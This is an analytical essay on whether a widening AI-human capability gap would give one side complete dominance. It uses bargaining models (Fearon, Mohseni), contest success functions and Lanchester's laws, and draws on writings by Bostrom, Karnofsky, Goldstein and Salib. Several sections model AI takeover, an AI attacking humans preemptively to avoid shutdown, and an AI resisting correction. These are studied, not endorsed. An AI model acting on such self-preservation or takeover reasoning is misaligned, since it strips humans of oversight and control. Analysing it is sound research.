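# Whether a growing capability gap between AI and humanity would give one side complete dominance

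## What complete dominance would mean

A conflict between humanity and advanced AI systems could take two forms. In a comparable-capability conflict, the two sides are close enough in strength that each has a real chance of winning and can hurt the other badly, so both have reasons to bargain. Under complete dominance, one side is so much stronger that it can take what it wants and ignore the other's objections. Writers on AI risk have described both, and they disagree about whether a growing capability gap between AI and humanity would lead to complete dominance.

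In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, borrows a model from political science in which two parties weigh a war against a settlement. He applies it only to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and hold roughly human-level power. He thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk, and dramatically stronger ones would make strategic models pointless. Such models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power approaches its limit. This leaves a wide middle range, though his short discussion does not settle where that range ends.

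Complete dominance is usually discussed in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the time and place. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An advantage would meet Bostrom's definition even if using it to take over the world caused enormous destruction.

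Holden Karnofsky made a blunter claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even against the combined forces of the entire world. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate with one another. He argues only that such an attack could succeed, which is a weaker claim than that it would almost certainly succeed or would succeed easily.

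### Four conditions

Neither Bostrom's term nor Karnofsky's claim covers everything the ant-hill comparison suggests. A working label for the full outcome is *absolute superiority*, meaning that one side can defeat the other completely, with negligible losses of its own, and make its victory last. Absolute superiority has four conditions.

1. Near-certain victory: if it came to a fight, the stronger side's chance of winning, written p, would be close to 1.
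2. Negligible cost: the winner would lose almost nothing it values, whether in the fighting or by having to do without the loser afterwards.
3. Victory over the whole opponent: no part of the other side would keep the means to resist.
4. Permanence: the loser could not recover, and nobody else could later overturn the result.

A side can meet some of these and fail others. The person on the ant-hill, for example, is certain to win and loses nothing by it, but she has beaten only one colony. The world's other ants carry on as before, and a new colony may settle on the same spot next summer.

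A nuclear first strike might permanently destroy a rival's government and army, but it would fall short of complete dominance if a few surviving missiles destroyed several of the attacker's own cities. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog series on how an actor might come to dominate the world, Pimpale counts this kind of retaliation among the main objections to the idea that one could. He also shows that what counts as an acceptable loss depends on the attacker. A terrorist group might accept a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a few people with immunity, but a democratic government could not. An AI system that had no use for people might lose almost nothing in an attack that an elected government would regard as ruinous.

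Pimpale's example of a lead that did not last is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both governments knew the lead would be short, since the Soviet Union had its own programme under way and spies inside the American one. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower was appalled by how many people it would kill, and the chance was gone once the Soviet Union had bombers and then intercontinental missiles. It is also unclear whether the United States would have won. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought that a few bombs followed quickly by more could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry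 in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

Secret weapons tend not to meet the near-certainty requirement. Pimpale's example is a drone swarm that an AI company hides from its own government. If the company used the swarm before anyone discovered it, it might win completely and with few losses. But someone might find the swarm first, and the probability of victory, p, has to account for that risk as well as everything that could go wrong during the attack.

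Permanence is the most demanding of the four. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described the end state it requires, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including internal threats. *Scenarios and branch points* uses a similarly strict definition of decisive strategic advantage itself, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Pimpale's definition is less strict. An actor needs only the ability, and a plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. An enforceable treaty could achieve that without any fighting, and the losing side would still have its armies.

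### Capability, resources and power

Goldstein's middle range is a range of power, but he describes human-level power as having broadly the abilities that humans have, which conflates power with capability. Capability is how well a side performs tasks such as planning, research, engineering and persuasion. Power is what a side can bring about against opposition. It also depends on resources, position and allies, so a brilliant general without an army has little power.

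The difference between capability and power is hard to see in games, because the rules give each player the pieces. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) judges whether a machine is superhuman by comparing it with human players in tournaments whose format experts have agreed on. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but wars have no agreed format, and one side may start with all the resources. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money and control over technologies such as computing and energy generation as forms of power, since an agent can use them for almost any goal.

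One side could defeat the other through greater capability or through greater numbers and resources. *AI can win a conflict against us* illustrates the first with chimpanzees, which are physically stronger than humans but would lose if they all banded together against us, even if they matched us in number. Karnofsky's central case depends on numbers and resources. He supposes AI systems no more capable than a person working remotely at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so many copies could run on the hardware used to train it. On estimates he takes from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with human-level AI arriving around 2036, whoever trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of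 the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

A calculation in the discussion under Grace's post supports the opposite conclusion. It starts with an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output (on a simple reading, ten trillion dollars' worth), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that the team need not outproduce everyone, since it could target only the armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that it would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that he thought others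 were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force.

Karnofsky and Christiano consider different scenarios, so their views don't really conflict. Christiano describes a single project that starts small and has to outgrow everyone else. Karnofsky describes an AI population that grows large because people throughout the economy find it profitable to run more copies, and he then supposes that the copies act together. Both think a side still has to convert skill into resources, and for Christiano the speed of that conversion matters a great deal. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

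### Three separate questions

Arguments about dominance often run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Complete dominance is logically possible if there is a consistent description of a world in which all four conditions hold, even if no such case has been observed. This bar is low, but the strictest versions of dominance make it harder to meet than it looks, because a countermeasure to every possible move must cover moves the weaker side has not yet thought of.

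A growing capability gap would not necessarily give one side complete dominance. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, gives the first proposition of his argument as the claim that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world. If "sufficient" means "however much it takes", the proposition is true but uninformative. If it means a definite amount, that amount has to be specified, and the critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. A gap can also widen every year without reaching a given threshold, or widen without limit while the weaker side still controls something the stronger side cannot do without. Specialists treat the question as open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research questions what a decisive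 strategic advantage would look like, what level of intelligence it would require, and whether cyberattacks or persuasion alone could provide it.

If the capability gap alone would not give one side complete dominance, further conditions would also have to hold. Judging how likely they are requires evidence about particulars such as nuclear submarines, power stations, chip factories, the speed of AI research, and the loyalties of the people and machines on each side. Someone can consistently believe that complete dominance is a coherent idea and that these conditions are unlikely to hold.

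None of this determines which side would dominate. *AI can win a conflict against us* describes a weak AI that simply obeys people, one of roughly equal power that makes deals with them, and a far more capable one that may try to seize control. When AI is weak, humans have the advantage, and the four conditions apply to them just as they do to AI. People who can shut down the servers will almost certainly win a fight with the system running on them. But they lose whatever useful work the system was doing, and any copies running elsewhere remain undefeated. The human position is weakest on permanence. As long as AI systems keep improving, humans can expect their lead to end, as the United States could with its atomic monopoly.

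### Who expects dominance and who doubts it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published statements of AI researchers, executives and commentators into three camps. It is not a poll and does not count how many experts belong to each camp. Amadori, Behrens and their colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.

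Proponents of the dominance view believe that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will be able to neutralise its rivals with little loss and then maintain an unassailable world order. Amadori and colleagues call this decisive strategic advantage, but because their definition requires both low losses and permanence, it is much closer to absolute superiority than Bostrom's own definition was. Proponents argue that once AI systems do most AI research themselves, a small lead will compound (an intelligence explosion), and the leader will then use its better AI to build better weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the clearest example of this view, wrote in 2024 that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power without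 significant casualties. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also quoted in the survey, compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

The extinction camp largely shares these expectations about pace and power, and agrees that so large a gap would be decisive. But its members think people will lose control of the superintelligence, so the AI will hold the advantage and humanity as a whole will lose.

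Most doubt comes from the replacement camp, which expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all the rest. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun fits in this camp. The survey lists his probability of human extinction from AI as 0%, against more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger. Amadori and colleagues report that the camp is confident mainly because it expects progress to be slow and current methods to fall short of human-level AI. This is a reason to think the gap will not open soon, but not a reason to doubt that a large gap would bring complete dominance.

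The camps also overlap more than the scheme suggests, as the 2026 conference version of the survey acknowledges. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears in all three, for writing that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, for putting the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and for an essay in which AI transforms science and medicine while the existing political order survives.

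The more useful sceptics grant a large lead but question what it would achieve. Pimpale collects several of their points: a new weapon may need energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence; it may fail on first use; and secrets leak. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that slow progress in robotics could delay weapons manufacturing, at least in the short term, and that rivals could catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, the files that contain a trained system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that a decisive military advantage would have to include the ability to undermine a nuclear power's threat of retaliation.

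These objections all concern one state's advantage over another, and some are weaker in a conflict between AI and humanity while others are stronger. Stolen weights help a rival government catch up, but they don't protect people from the AI systems themselves and may only add to the number of copies. Slow progress in robotics limits an AI population more than a state, because a state with superintelligence and poor robots still has soldiers and factory workers, whereas an AI population with poor robots has to find people willing to do its physical work.

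## What the weaker side can still demand as the gap widens

An AI population would have to offer people something if it needed them for physical work or if they could hurt it badly in a fight. Either condition gives the weaker side leverage, meaning it can get concessions from an opponent that could beat it. How much leverage it keeps as the gap widens depends on its chance of winning, how damaging a fight would be, and how much the stronger side needs it.

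### The price of a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides fight instead of agreeing on a settlement. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Goldstein's paper on AI and war builds on Fearon's model.

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the stronger side wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Win or lose, fighting causes the stronger side losses of c, measured as a fraction of what is at stake. It therefore expects p - c from a war on average, and should accept any peaceful share of at least that much. That leaves at most 1 - p + c for the weaker side. The least the weaker side should accept is its chance of winning, 1 - p, minus its own losses from fighting. Both sides prefer any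 division between those two limits to a war.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 - $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The table shows how the weaker side's limit changes with p and c.

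| Chance that the stronger side wins (p) | Its cost of fighting (c) | Least it will accept (p - c) | Most the weaker side can get (1 - p + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With even odds (p = 0.5) and war losses of c = 0.1, the weaker side can demand up to 0.6 of the prize. At p = 0.99 and c = 0.01, it can demand at most 0.02. Dominance is complete only in the limit where 1 - p and c both fall to zero, so a high p is not enough. A side that would lose 99 times in 100 but can destroy 30% of the value can still demand up to 0.31. Goldstein's version of the model is slightly different, with war destroying a fraction of the prize, but it gives the same result. If the stronger side is certain to win but war would destroy a fifth of the resources, war is worth 0.8 to it and the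 weaker side can demand the other 0.2.

These figures are upper limits, and the weaker side may get much less. At p = 0.99, with a cost of 0.01 to each side, the weaker side expects to gain nothing from a war (a 1% chance of winning, minus the cost), so it would accept any share to avoid one. A settlement could give it anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

Fearon also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, that neither enjoys gambling on all or nothing, and that there is a true probability of victory, even if each side estimates it differently. In his model, the winner takes everything, nobody is left to resist, and the two sides never fight again. He therefore assumes two of the four conditions for complete dominance, victory over the whole opponent and permanence, and studies the other two.

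When the two sides disagree about who would win a war, there can be no deal that both would accept. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake, each will insist on at least 70%, and no division gives both of them that. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into odds of military victory, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. He also expects some people to be certain they would win, because they can't imagine AI systems as anything but docile. A side gains little in negotiations from leverage that the other side doesn't believe in, even if that leverage would prove real in a war.

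### When the stronger side needs the weaker

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war gets full use of the prize. But if the winner had relied on the loser's work, the prize would be worth less after the war. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni models this kind of dependence in a preprint, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal with a far more capable AI would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI existed.

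Peace doesn't guarantee that humans will be at least as well off as they were before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for humans could be worse than what they had before. Everyone can therefore prefer a deal to a breakdown even if the deal leaves humans worse off than before AI.

In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 - e^(-sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 - 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans need only a share of 1/s to match that payoff. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans need a fifth of them. Mohseni mostly uses a factor of three, which makes the required share a third.

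The AI in this part of the model is indifferent to humans and tries only to produce as much as possible of whatever its goal is. With human cooperation, it produces its capability times the share it keeps. If it takes everything and does without people, it produces only a fraction of its full output, and that fraction is called its independence. An independence of 0 means it can produce nothing without people, and 1 means it loses nothing without them. The AI will therefore give up a share x only if 1 - x is greater than its independence. At an independence of 0.7, it might give up a share of up to 0.3 to keep people working.

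Both sides can gain from a deal only if the share humans need is smaller than 1 minus independence. With a required share of a fifth, independence has to stay below 0.8. (This assumes that a fifth is also enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they needed 0.3, independence would have to stay below 0.7.)

Humans can also get more by threatening to inflict a loss on the AI if talks fail. Mohseni measures this loss as a fraction of the AI's full output and adds it to the limit, so the share humans need must be smaller than 1 - independence + the loss they can inflict. At an independence of 0.9, the AI would concede only 0.1 for human work, which is less than the fifth humans need. If people could also destroy 15% of its output, it would concede up to 0.25, and they could keep their fifth. At full independence, the AI would concede nothing for human work, so people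 would need to be able to destroy more than 20% of its output. Mohseni doesn't call this last arrangement a mutualism, since the AI would be better off if there were no humans.

### Why capability drops out

The condition for exchange does not depend on the AI's capability. Suppose an AI with an independence of 0.7 is considering a deal that leaves humans a fifth of all resources in return for their help. If its capability is 100, it produces 80 with the deal and 70 without. If its capability is 10,000, it produces 8,000 with the deal and 7,000 without. It takes the deal in both cases, because greater capability increases what it gains from human help and what it could do alone by the same factor.

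In this model, a widening capability gap would not by itself reduce human leverage, however large the gap became. Leverage erodes because capability is linked to other factors, and Mohseni says he assumes these links rather than deriving them. He assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, the losses humans can impose shrink relative to what it can produce, its bargaining power grows, and humans stand to lose more if talks fail.

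A wider capability gap could plausibly make AI independent of people if AI can eventually do all the work people do and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. But Mohseni allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they have in the past, in which case AI might always depend on people.

The assumption about the damage humans can impose may not hold. If people can destroy a fixed amount, say 10 units of output, an AI producing 100 units would lose a tenth of its output, while one producing 10,000 would lose a thousandth. But some threats grow with the AI's output. People who control half of an AI's electricity supply can roughly halve its output at either level. Which kind of threat humans would have depends on who runs the power stations and factories, and the model is too abstract to determine that.

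### Getting a deal and getting a good one

The condition for exchange guarantees only that a mutually beneficial deal exists. Which deal the two sides reach depends on their bargaining power, which Mohseni takes to include factors such as patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. He uses a standard formula that picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, weighted by their bargaining power. He writes bargaining power as p, the same letter Fearon uses for the chance of winning a war, but a side could have a lot of one and little of the other.

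An AI that depends completely on people would rather give up almost everything than lose their cooperation. But if it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if talks collapsed, whichever is more. Suppose a collapse would leave humans with half of their pre-AI payoff. With productivity at five times its old level, the AI can match that by giving them just under 8% of resources, and they end up half as well off as before.

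Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one without relying on the AI's goodwill in only 36.8%. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters and do not measure how likely each outcome is. In his main worked example, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, and humans need a third of resources. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until independence reaches 0.67, but humans stop getting one at about 0.34.

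The leverage in Mohseni's model can't be added to the leverage in Fearon's, even though the formulas 1 - independence + imposed cost and 1 - p + c look alike. With p = 0.5, c = 0.1, an independence of 0.5 and no imposed cost, the weaker side gets at most 0.6 in Fearon's model and at most 0.5 in Mohseni's, so the sum would be 1.1, more than there is to divide. The formulas differ in what happens when talks fail. Fearon's model assumes a war that the stronger side might lose, while in Mohseni's the AI carries on producing by itself and the chance of defeating it plays no part. Dependence can enter Fearon's model by making victory worth less. If the winner could get only half the value out of the prize, a war would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.15 to the stronger side, and the weaker side could ask for up to 0.85.

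### Comparative advantage and cheap humans

Many economists would object that people will always have something to offer. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people can still find work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. His reason is that trade depends on comparative advantage, which means being good at something relative to the other things one could be doing.

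Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human see the patient. Smith thinks the argument holds even if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, which raises the cost of diverting it to lesser ones.

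The argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Computing power fits, since human brains don't run on chips, but energy limits both. Smith himself raises the example of horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed urban land and human attention that had become more valuable elsewhere, and their numbers collapsed. If chips became so easy to make that energy was the only bottleneck, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith added that he had claimed only that well-paid human work was possible, and that he favoured some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can take. Other writers are less hopeful. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law keeps wages above subsistence, and *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage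 Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail once AI is strong enough.

In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means that people add something to output, so the AI's independence is below 1. But this protects them only if what they add is worth more than the share they need. If Smith's doctor and engineer were the whole economy, with the AI as the engineer, they would produce $2,200 together and the AI would produce $2,000 alone. The AI's independence would be 2,000/2,200, or about 0.91. It would therefore concede at most 9% of resources to keep the doctor at work, but she needs 20%.

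If several AIs bid for her help, her share would rise, though never past that 9%. But if the AI can hire any of a thousand similar doctors, they undercut one another until each gets only what she would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that dependence protects people only when they control something the AI can't get from anyone else.

Smith also assumes that people own the AI, so they receive its profits whatever happens to wages. One of his worries is that AI might come to own its own means of production. In a conflict between humans and AI, the two sides are fighting partly over that ownership.

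Growth helps the doctor more than comparative advantage does. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, she would need only 5% of them to live as well as before, and the 9% the AI leaves her would be enough. The more independent the AI, the more productivity has to rise. At an independence of 0.99, it would have to be more than 100 times its old level. At full independence no amount of growth is enough, because an indifferent AI loses something by leaving people any resources, however little they need. There may also be a minimum they need because, as Mohseni notes, people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

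### Rights to trade

Neither side can use the other's dependence on it as leverage unless the two can make deals. Under present law an AI system is property, so it can't sign a contract or keep what it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote the war paper, argue that this makes conflict the default. The owner of an AI with the wrong goals has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and a legal right to do so. The AI, expecting this, has strong reason to disable the humans first.

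Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of 0), so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had in peace. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better and that some of their conclusions depend on which game is used.

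Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A bare promise not to harm them isn't credible either, since humans would give something up by keeping it and gain nothing. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. Each trade creates new value, so the prospect of many future trades can make peace worth more than a successful attack. With their numbers, this requires trade to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better to attack as well (a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0), so each would still need some confidence that the other wouldn't attack.

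The proposal covers the same middle range of power as Goldstein's war paper. Salib and Goldstein set aside stronger systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk in attacking them. They expect the middle range to last, because comparative advantage may keep people useful to AI systems long after those systems have surpassed them. They don't assume that even a superintelligent AI would fall outside this range.

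Mohseni replies that rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trading with humans disappear as independence approaches 1. Courts and police could also protect people by making a breach costly, but this is another imposed cost, and it has to stay large relative to what the AI can produce. If laws still bind the AI after humans have lost all leverage, either another AI enforces them, in which case the outcome depends on what that AI cares about, or the AI obeys because of how people built it, which is a form of alignment. On this view, legal rights are most useful while humans could still hold their own without them, though rights might make that period much less violent.

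The same tests show why AI systems can demand so little while humans are the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein give the example of GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A company may depend heavily on AI and still owe nothing to any particular model, because it can replace that model with the next version or a competitor's. The model is like one of the thousand interchangeable doctors. It would gain leverage if its copies and rivals acted together, or if it could do damage before it was shut down. Salib and Goldstein add that the people who decide on a shutdown wouldn't bear most of that damage. The company would get the benefit of replacing a troublesome system even if retaliation harmed everyone.

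### Being able to destroy and having a reason to

An AI that no longer needs people has lost a reason to treat them well, though it may also have lost a reason to treat them badly. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) argues for giving AI agents legal freedoms, so that those with their own goals could pursue them openly and would have less reason to deceive people. Mohseni also credits Barnett with the point that an AI with limited wants has little reason to harm humans, because satisfying them takes few resources.

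In Fearon's model, c is the cost of war relative to what the winner stands to gain. Fearon remarks that two states with little to win from each other would have a large c even if they expected hardly any damage. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning and a war would cost it one unit of output. If everything humans own is worth 100 units to the AI, c is 0.01 and humans can keep at most 2% of it. If it is worth only one unit, with the same weapons, odds and damage, c is 1, war has a negative expected value for the AI, and it does better to let humans keep everything. So a side could be able to destroy its opponent at a trivial absolute cost and still have no reason to do it.

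Much therefore depends on how much a very capable AI would want. Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals is that, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more to the AI, without limit, compared with what it is worth to humans who have just enough to live as well as before. The premise rests partly on the familiar argument that almost any open-ended goal is easier to pursue with more resources. But it also requires the further assumption that the value of those resources keeps rising with capability.

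If the premise is true, a fully independent AI that humans can't hurt would have to care about almost nothing except their welfare to leave them a fifth of all resources. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (it cares about nothing else). A more capable AI gives up more output by leaving people that share, so it must put more weight on their welfare for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. By his formula, the weight has to be at least 0.76 when capability is 10, 0.97 when it is 100 and 0.997 when it is 1,000. The required weight climbs towards 1 whatever units are used for the two payoffs, though the exact numbers depend on those units.

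If the premise is false, the required weight stops rising. The premise could fail because human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, so that the share people need keeps shrinking. In Mohseni's model, the required weight then levels off below 1. He also reran all his parameter combinations with a goal whose value doesn't grow with capability. In the cases hardest on humans, where the AI had high independence and strong bargaining power and humans had a lot to lose, the typical required weight fell from 0.98 to 0.51. The proportion of cases in which exchange alone protected people stayed at 36.8%, because an AI that cares nothing for people gets no value from a share it gives away, however much it wants for itself.

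An AI could want so little that it never touches what humans have. Mohseni accepts that humans would then lose nothing if talks failed, even though the AI neither needed them nor cared about them. But an AI could also leave people much poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. This is Smith's worry about data centres on a larger scale.

People may value the ability to correct an AI as well as consumption. If they do, even an AI with modest wants has a reason to resist correction, which could change its goal. In a variant of the model that includes this preference, Mohseni finds that some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals are limited. The more effective the corrections, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept them.

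That brings back the motive in Salib and Goldstein's dilemma, where the AI attacks partly because it expects humans to shut it down. Such an AI might go to war even if it wanted very little. Its fear should fade as its lead grows, because humans who can't shut it down no longer threaten it, unless they can still build a rival AI that does. An unlimited desire for resources would not fade in the same way.

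## How a difference in capability becomes a chance of winning

Fearon's model takes the chance of winning, p, as given. Judging whether a growing capability gap would push p close to 1 requires a rule that converts the two sides' strengths into a chance of winning. Economists call such rules contest success functions, or "technologies of conflict", and use them for lawsuits, elections, strikes and wars. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, compares these functions to production functions, the formulas that relate labour and machines to output.

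### Ratios and differences

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the two main families in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). In the ratio form, a side with strength A beats a weaker side with strength B with probability

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Strength here means the resources a side commits, which one can multiply by how effectively it uses them. This makes strength closer to power than to capability. An AI population that is ten times as effective as its human opponents but has a tenth of their resources is only as strong as they are, so its chance of winning is 0.5.

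The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how reliably greater strength leads to victory. When m is close to 0, both sides have a nearly even chance of winning no matter which is stronger, but when m is very large, even a slight advantage almost guarantees a win.

| Decisiveness (m) | p with a twofold advantage | p with a tenfold advantage | p with a hundredfold advantage | Advantage needed for p = 0.99 |
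|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.91 | about 9,800-fold |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 99-fold |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | about 10-fold |

A side with ten times its opponent's strength would still lose about a quarter of the time at m = 0.5, but only one time in a hundred at m = 2. Nobody knows what m would be in a war between humans and AI, so even an exact measurement of the gap would leave p very uncertain.

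In the difference form, the odds depend on how far apart the two strengths are:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(A - B)))

Here k sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning, as m does in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer uses, a side with strength 110 against 100 wins about 60% of the time. So does a side with 1,010 against 1,000, although its lead is only 1% rather than 10%. The ratio form with m = 1 would give these two sides about a 52% and a 50% chance.

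The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters for any claim about a growing gap. Suppose an AI population has a strength of 200 and its human opponents have a strength of 100, and both then become ten times stronger because people have good AI tools too. The ratio is still two to one, so p doesn't change in the ratio form. In the difference form, the gap grows from 100 to 1,000, and p rises from 0.98 to almost 1.

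Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that keep working. He preferred the difference form where the losers have refuges, information is patchy, and the winner gets tired or distracted. In that form, a side that doesn't fight at all can still keep something, because it takes the victor effort to find and extract all the spoils. In one of his examples, p stands for a share of a prize worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort, and the second commits none but still keeps 6.7%. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opposing force, however small.

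People scattered over several continents look more like Hirshleifer's second case, while an AI that runs only in a few large data centres looks more like his first. An AI that could copy itself onto millions of ordinary computers would also have refuges.

### Luck

Both formulas are built so that p approaches 1 as the stronger side's lead grows without limit. Suppose instead that accidents neither side could foresee or prevent decide one conflict in ten, and that they favour each side equally often. The stronger side's chance of winning then can't exceed 0.95, however strong it becomes. Victory is nearly certain only if the contest is decisive enough for the available lead and accidents don't guarantee the weaker side a minimum chance of winning.

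Some models leave out chance. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of rival AI systems, the outcome depends only on how long attack and defence take and on the lag between the two sides.

How much luck matters depends partly on how many separate fights make up the conflict. A side with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent skirmishes has about a 98% chance of winning most of them. If a single surprise attack decides the conflict, its chance stays at 60%. A side that wants to win before anyone can react may therefore have to give up the better odds that come from many fights.

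### Numbers against quality

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat in which numbers matter more than quality. The model assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. A side that doubles its numbers does twice as much damage, and each of its units receives half as much because the enemy spreads its fire over twice as many targets. Doubling the numbers therefore makes the force four times as strong, while doubling the quality of each unit makes it only twice as strong. Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, fighting strength equals quality times the square of numbers. A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs units of a hundred times the quality to be evenly matched.

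The same equations give the winner's losses. If 1,000 units fight 100 of the same quality to the finish, about 995 of the 1,000 survive. If the 100 units instead have 200 times the quality of their opponents, twice what they need for equality, they win but lose 29 units. To reduce their losses to about half a unit, they need 10,000 times the quality. In the model, a small, skilled force can have well over the quality it needs for certain victory and still suffer heavy losses, which would rule out absolute superiority.

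Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's equations as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which m is infinitely large and the side with the greater quality-adjusted strength always wins. Lanchester's square law also assumes that a force can concentrate its fire. If units have to fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass, extra numbers only replace losses, and tenfold quality is enough to match tenfold numbers.

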